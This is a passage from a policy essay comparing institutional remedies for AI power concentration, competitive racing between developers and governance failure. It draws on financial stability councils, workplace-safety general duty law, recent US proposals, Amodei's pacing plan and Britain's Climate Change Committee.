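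The lost cases eventually helped OSHA argue for a heat standard. Its 2024 proposal cites the defeat over the roofing worker, in which the commissioners themselves mentioned how hard it was to judge heat cases without one. Under the proposal, employers would need protective plans once the heat index, which combines temperature and humidity, reached 80°F, with further measures above 90°F. They would also have to give new workers time to get used to the heat. Inspectors could then check for a plan, water and rest breaks without proving in every case that heat is dangerous. In June 2026 OSHA also extended its heat inspection programme through 2031, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *Federal Heat Safety Enforcement Program Extended Through 2031* (2026), so inspectors will keep gathering evidence even if the rule stalls.

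Early cases can thus provide evidence for a rule, but passing it and keeping it in force still depend on votes. Five states already had their own heat rules when OSHA proposed a federal one, including California, which adopted its outdoor rule in 2005. OSHA finished a specific rule on ergonomics, but Congress cancelled it, and a quarter of a century later federal inspectors still have only the general duty clause for ergonomic hazards.

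## Would a council or a catch-all mandate work for AI?

Neither remedy would deal with all three risks. A council could find gaps between regulators and collect evidence of racing, but it would have few supervisors to coordinate. A catch-all duty could stop some of the careless behaviour that racing encourages, one company at a time. Neither would do much about power concentration, especially if the government itself were gaining the power.

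### Six conditions

The records of financial councils and catch-all laws suggest six conditions for a remedy that works:

- **A clear owner.** One body has the duty, and its officials cannot pass the problem to somebody else.
- **Access to the facts.** They can make companies, and if necessary ministries, hand over records.
- **Power over the cause.** They can change the behaviour that creates the risk, or make somebody else change it.
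- **Independence from those overseen.** The people they watch do not choose, pay or dismiss them.
- **Blame for inaction.** Outsiders can tell when officials have done nothing and can make them pay a price for it.
- **Survival in court.** Their decisions withstand a legal challenge from a rich company.

These conditions can conflict. MetLife sued over its designation because the designation had legal force, but a company has little reason to sue over a report.

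### A council with few supervisors to coordinate

The verdicts below are for a fairly strong American council that Congress would create by statute. Its members would be the heads of the agencies that deal with AI and a few independent experts. The council could demand records from companies, and agencies would have to follow its recommendations or explain why they didn't.

| Condition | Power concentration | Competitive dynamics | Governance failure |
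|---|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Partly. The council must watch for it, but each member can leave the response to another | Partly. Competition and safety officials would want different responses | Yes. Finding gaps between agencies is a council's main job |
| Access to the facts | Partly. It could demand companies' records, but not a president's or an army's | Partly. It could see American testing schedules, but not Chinese ones | Yes. Its members run many of the agencies in question |
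| Power over the cause | No. Only courts and legislatures can break up a company or restrain a president | Partly. A member agency could set a minimum testing period if it had the authority | No. Congress controls mandates and budgets |
| Independence | No. Most members would owe their jobs to the president | Partly. Members don't work for the companies, but their government wants American companies to win | No. Members would be judging their own agencies |
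| Blame for inaction | No. The harm is slow and has no agreed measure | Partly. Published figures on testing time would reveal a decline | Partly. Critics would have one body to question, but its members would share the blame |
| Survival in court | Yes. The council could only report, which leaves little to challenge | Partly. Advice is safe, but companies could challenge a rule that followed from it | Yes. Advice to other agencies rarely ends in court |

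The biggest difference from finance is that AI has too few supervisors. When a financial council finds a danger, it can often turn to a member that already inspects the companies involved and can write rules for them. No federal agency supervises AI developers in this way. Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, notes that regulators largely depend on what developers report about themselves or on access that developers grant voluntarily.

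The nearest American equivalents are in the states. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) covers laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. But Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that in June a bipartisan House group proposed a framework that would let federal law override state AI laws for three years. A council that began work during those years might have even fewer supervisors to bring together. Europe is better placed because the AI Office already has binding powers over developers. The United States would do better to create a supervisor first and a council later.

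AI also lacks agreed indicators. Bank supervisors can compare a bank's capital with its risky assets and see whether the ratio is falling. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests that AI companies measure how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides up its computing power. Anthropic expects its own figures would change if companies coordinated on pace, so they may partly reflect the race between companies. But they can't show whether a rival's plans led a company to cut its tests, and they are even further from measuring how easily a leader could govern without other people's consent.

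Finance and AI development both cross borders, but central banks have negotiated common capital rules for decades. Chatham House argues that the United States has no incentive to accept international limits on an industry it could regulate at home, and that China cannot accept outside inspection of its models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It expects lasting international rules only after a crisis, as Buzbee's theory also predicts. There has been a little progress since. In a footnote to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) applauds the White House for steps towards an incident hotline with China. A hotline could help both governments after an accident, but it wouldn't slow AI development in either country.

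Finally, the government itself may be gaining power, whereas financial councils mostly watch private companies. If a president were replacing reluctant officials with obedient AI systems, most of the people responsible for warning about it would be that president's appointees. Independent experts with fixed terms could object in public, but they would be a minority and would depend on the other members' agencies for information.

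### Could the Super Intelligence Force do the job?

Like a council, the Force has some members who control important powers. Ferguson runs the FTC, and Bessent, whom Carter lists as a member, already chairs the financial council. They could share what their agencies know about AI companies and settle disputes over who does what, which would ease one kind of governance failure.

The Force would be a poor watchdog, though. No public document gives it a duty to look for structural risks, a right to demand records or an obligation to report to Congress. Trump announced it days after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026). No public safeguard protects the Force from those companies' influence, although the meeting does not prove that they have any. The Force's main goal is American leadership, so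 members who concluded that the race was making American companies careless would have to recommend something that seemed to conflict with that goal.

The president could order the Force to publish a yearly assessment of how competition affects safety testing. This would be inexpensive and worth trying. But the Force reports to the president, who could cancel the order or edit the assessment, so it could not credibly monitor presidential power.

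### A catch-all duty and a shortened test

Suppose Congress required AI developers to keep their work free of recognised hazards likely to cause death, serious injury or major damage, and let one agency inspect their records and enforce the duty. A developer normally tests each new model for eight weeks. Its executives learn that a rival is about to release, so they stop testing after three weeks and release first. One of them writes to a colleague that they would have lost the market by waiting. The agency wants to act, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

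It would first have to prove that there is a hazard, and a short test is not necessarily one, since the developer may have found quicker methods. The developer's own history would be the best evidence against it. If testers found a serious flaw only after the third week in three of its last ten models, the chance that it has now released a flaw it would otherwise have caught is roughly

3 / 10 = 30%

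Ten models is a small sample, and the developer would argue that its new methods find flaws sooner. Still, a judge might accept the figure if the developer's engineers had warned about it. A new developer with no such history would be much harder to challenge.

Recognition of the danger is easier to prove, because most leading developers publish safety frameworks listing the dangers they test for, and the testing team has probably put its objections in writing. The executive's message is weaker evidence than it appears, since it only shows that the executive knew about a rival.

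Whether the likely harm is serious enough depends on what the missing tests were for. American workplace law requires officials to show that an accident would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened, but not that an accident is probable. Under a similar rule, the agency could probably win if the developer had skipped tests of whether its AI could help with biological weapons, but would probably lose if the tests had concerned political persuasion, because a small shift in many people's opinions is neither an injury nor damage.

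The agency would struggle to prove cause if it waited for a disaster. Suppose someone uses the model to attack a hospital's computers. The agency would have to show that five more weeks of testing would probably have exposed the weakness, and a 30% chance is well short of that. If it acts before any harm, it only has to show that releasing the model created a hazard, and it doesn't have to prove that the rival caused the shorter test. This makes the case easier to win, but the court could punish the developer without ruling on the race.

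The developer's eight-week testing schedule from last year is good evidence that testing for that long is feasible now, much as SeaWorld's own barriers were evidence of a feasible remedy. Its lawyers might answer that waiting would protect nobody, because customers would use the rival's model, which might be no safer. That is a serious economic argument but a weaker legal one, since the duty concerns the developer's own conduct. The agency would also have to order particular tests, because LabMD showed that judges may throw out an order that only demands something "reasonable".

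A well-prepared agency could therefore win this case, but probably too late. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays from Amodei's essay that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A contested case could easily last longer than that. The agency would also have to investigate the rival separately, and a rival in another country might be out of reach. A large penalty could make executives more careful next time, but a specific rule requiring the same minimum tests of every developer would work faster.

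The catch-all duty would do much less about power concentration and governance failure:

| Condition | Power concentration | Competitive dynamics | Governance failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear owner | Partly. One agency could act against companies, but nobody could use the duty against the state | Yes. One agency would enforce it against every developer in the country | No. The duty falls on developers, not on regulators |
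| Access to the facts | Partly. Inspectors could read a company's files, but these say little about the balance of power | Yes. Inspectors could read testing schedules and internal messages | No. Inspectors could not examine other agencies |
| Power over the cause | No. One company cannot correct a whole market | Partly. The agency could order better tests at home, but not abroad | No. Punishing a company does not repair a weak law |
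| Independence | No. The agency would belong to a government that may be gaining power | Partly. Politicians who want a national champion could discourage cases | No. Officials would have to accuse themselves or their superiors |
| Blame for inaction | No. There may be no accident to draw attention to their neglect | Partly. After an accident, critics could ask why officials had not acted | No. Critics could not name a case that officials should have brought |
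| Survival in court | No. Judges would be unlikely to accept that political influence is a "hazard" | Partly. A case about missing tests could succeed, but one about racing in general would fail | No. There would be no defendant |

If Congress extended the duty to cover political power, officials would have to prove that one company's size, rather than the choices of its rivals or the government, was likely to damage democracy. They would also have to find a remedy that the company could carry out alone.

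### Proposals for new institutions and slower development

Several well-known proposals would address racing, at least within one country, but none would make anyone responsible for power concentration as a whole.

The Geotechnology Stability Board is the closest proposal to a council. The political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran an AI company, suggested it in *The AI Power Paradox*, a 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay. They took the idea partly from the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators from large economies coordinate without binding powers. The new board would help national regulators respond to disruption from AI and keep companies from moving to countries with weaker rules, so it would mainly address governance failure. Bremmer and Suleyman also wanted technology companies to take part, which would give officials better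 information but make them less independent. For the race between the United States and China, they proposed a separate regime similar to arms control.

The United Nations has since created a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. Chatham House warns that the UN's search for consensus may produce only measures that its least willing members accept. It also concludes that no international institution has yet made substantial progress on governing AI.

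In July 2026, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow everyone down together. They include Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, so people at rival companies agree about the problem. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop these tools, but they did not say which institution should use them.

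Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. Their September bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, would create a cabinet-level agency to monitor advanced AI at every stage of development. It would ban superintelligence and pause advanced development until the agency had working rules. Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that developers would then need federal approval before deployment. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

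This would make one agency clearly responsible for racing between companies in the United States, because no developer could gain by releasing a system before the agency approved it. It would also address part of the danger to democracy, since the ban covers AI able to plan and carry out the overthrow of the US government. But it would do little about a president who used weaker systems to replace reluctant officials, and the head of a cabinet department answers to the president. The bill also directs the United States to seek international agreements, which no agency could guarantee. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress, and Trump has resisted calls for more oversight.

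Amodei's plan of November 2026 is more moderate. In his September essay, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, had warned that commercial incentives could cause a race to the bottom. He now wants legislation for companies at or near the frontier, though he rejects a general pause. As Parekh summarises it, the plan has five parts:

- Companies would assess risks whenever they started to train a frontier model or use it internally, not only before its release.
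- Government or licensed testers would examine models and could block both training and release.
- Outside evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's, much as bank supervisors do.
- Companies would wait before using a much stronger model to improve the next one.
- If a model reached a set level of capability without matching progress on safety, its developer could not train or deploy it.

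Together, the evaluators and the power to block training would create the kind of supervisor that an American AI council now lacks. If Congress named one agency to run the system, that agency would also be responsible for domestic racing. Governance failure would become less likely because officials would know more and could act sooner. Amodei's June essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, criticizes the slowness of political institutions, comparing them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. But his five principles do not address how much computing power or political influence one company may have.

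The waiting period shows how far a company will go alone. Amodei recommends that the law require 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, links the difference to investors and the race with other developers. Anthropic has also delayed the next model's main training by at least six weeks, a real sacrifice in such a close race.

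The mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, imagines six more generations of models once AI can improve itself. On that assumption, the waits would add up to

6 × 14 = 84 days

With Amodei's legal minimum, the waits would total 360 to 540 days. These totals probably overstate the slowdown, because researchers could keep working with older models during each wait. Anthropic calls its own wait an experiment and may lengthen it. The plan has not attracted much support, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly reception outside the company.

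On the same day that Amodei published his plan, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits" on how far superintelligence may exceed people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each limit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman also wrote that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the evolving limits a fancy way of saying that there are no limits, presumably because each limit can move.

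A limit also needs a measure, and Pachocki suggested perplexity, which captures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is

e^L

where L, the loss, is the average of −ln p, and p is the probability that the model gave to each word that actually came next. A model that gave every correct word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. At one in four, it would be 4. Lower numbers are better, so a limit on capability would be a floor on perplexity. In the passage that Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes, Pachocki acknowledges that the figures tell competitors where OpenAI stands. Publishing them was therefore a modest sacrifice.

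On 4 December Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, published his company's figures and welcomed shared measures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game and would push developers towards reinforcement learning. This later stage of training teaches a model to write code and solve problems, and loss does not reflect it. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still make its model much more capable. Loss could still be a useful measure, but a regulator would need other measures too, and people inside the companies to check them.

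Under Pachocki's version, each developer would adopt the common limits individually, so no one but the competing companies would be responsible for addressing the race between them. If the companies made a formal agreement instead, they would face the antitrust problem again.

| Proposal | Power concentration | Competitive dynamics | Governance failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geotechnology Stability Board | No owner | No owner, though officials could discuss it | Partly. The board would look for gaps between countries |
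| *Pacing the Frontier* | No owner | No owner yet | No owner |
| The department in the bill by Sanders and Casar | No owner, apart from AI that could overthrow the government | An owner within the United States | Partly. One agency would have the duty and power to control advanced AI |
| The plan by Amodei | No owner | An owner within the United States, if Congress names one agency | Partly. Officials would have more facts and power |
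| OpenAI's limits | No owner | The companies themselves | No owner |

### A watchdog that reports to the legislature

A third remedy is an independent watchdog that must collect evidence and report it to the legislature but has no power to regulate anyone. Britain's Climate Change Committee works roughly this way. Under the Climate Change Act 2008, the government must set a limit on national emissions for each five-year period. The Committee advises on the limits and tells Parliament every year whether the government is on course to meet them, and ministers must publish a reply.

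The Committee's strength is making neglect visible. Members of Parliament know whom to question, and ministers cannot claim that nobody warned them. Because the limits are law, others can enforce them too. Campaign groups persuaded the High Court in 2022 and 2024 that the government's plans for meeting the limits were unlawful.

A similar body for AI could publish how long each developer tests its models, who owns the country's computing power, and which government decisions no longer need a person who could refuse. It would need a legal right to records from companies and ministries. It would do better than a council on independence and blame, and its reports would be hard to challenge in court. It would do worse on power over the cause, because the legislature could choose not to act on its reports.

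Two weaknesses of the British model matter more for AI. Emissions have an agreed unit, whereas a watchdog on power concentration would have to defend its choice of measures every year. The British government also funds the Committee and helps choose its members, which would be a bad arrangement for a body monitoring the government itself. The legislature should appoint the members instead, with some seats for the opposition. The US Government Accountability Office already has some of this independence, because the president alone cannot dismiss its head.

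Such a body would still need lasting political support. Kemi Badenoch, the leader of Britain's Conservatives, promised in 2025 to repeal the Climate Change Act.

### The case against a single owner

Some people may not want any single body to be responsible for these risks. How much power a company, an army or a president should have is a political question, and expertise cannot settle citizens' disagreements about it. If an agency of specialists decided that one company had become too influential, it would be making a choice that belongs to voters and their representatives.

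The owner could also become a danger. An agency that could see inside every AI company, stop any training run and decide who may use the strongest models would be very useful to anyone who wanted to seize power. Even without a coup, its officials could approve the market leader's model quickly and keep a challenger waiting. They might do this innocently, because the leader could afford better lawyers and more safety staff. And if a sole regulator made a mistake, there would be no other agency to catch it, as there could be under the overlapping powers that Freeman and Rossi defend.

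These objections are strongest against a regulator with broad powers over political influence and weaker against a body that only investigates and reports. Britain's Parliament wrote the country's long-term climate target into law, and the Committee assesses progress towards it without deciding how much warming people should accept. An AI watchdog could likewise report that five companies own most of the computing power and let elected politicians decide whether that is too much.

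The dangerous powers can also go to different institutions. The watchdog could hold the evidence, a safety agency could enforce testing rules, the competition authority could challenge mergers, and courts could review all of them. Buzbee's theory requires only that one body have a clear duty to act first. Other agencies would still have their own powers if the watchdog failed.

The objection is still partly right. Choosing what to measure is also political, since a report on computing power will alarm different people than a report on government surveillance. A body with access to companies' secrets also has power, even if it can't give orders. Fixed terms, members from several parties and published methods would limit these problems but not remove them.

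If no institution is responsible for these risks, executives and officials still make decisions about them, often in private. A single regulator seems worth the danger for racing between companies, where the harm is easier to define and a common rule would help everyone who wants to be careful, provided that courts and the legislature can check the regulator. For power concentration, different institutions should hold the duty to monitor and the power to act.
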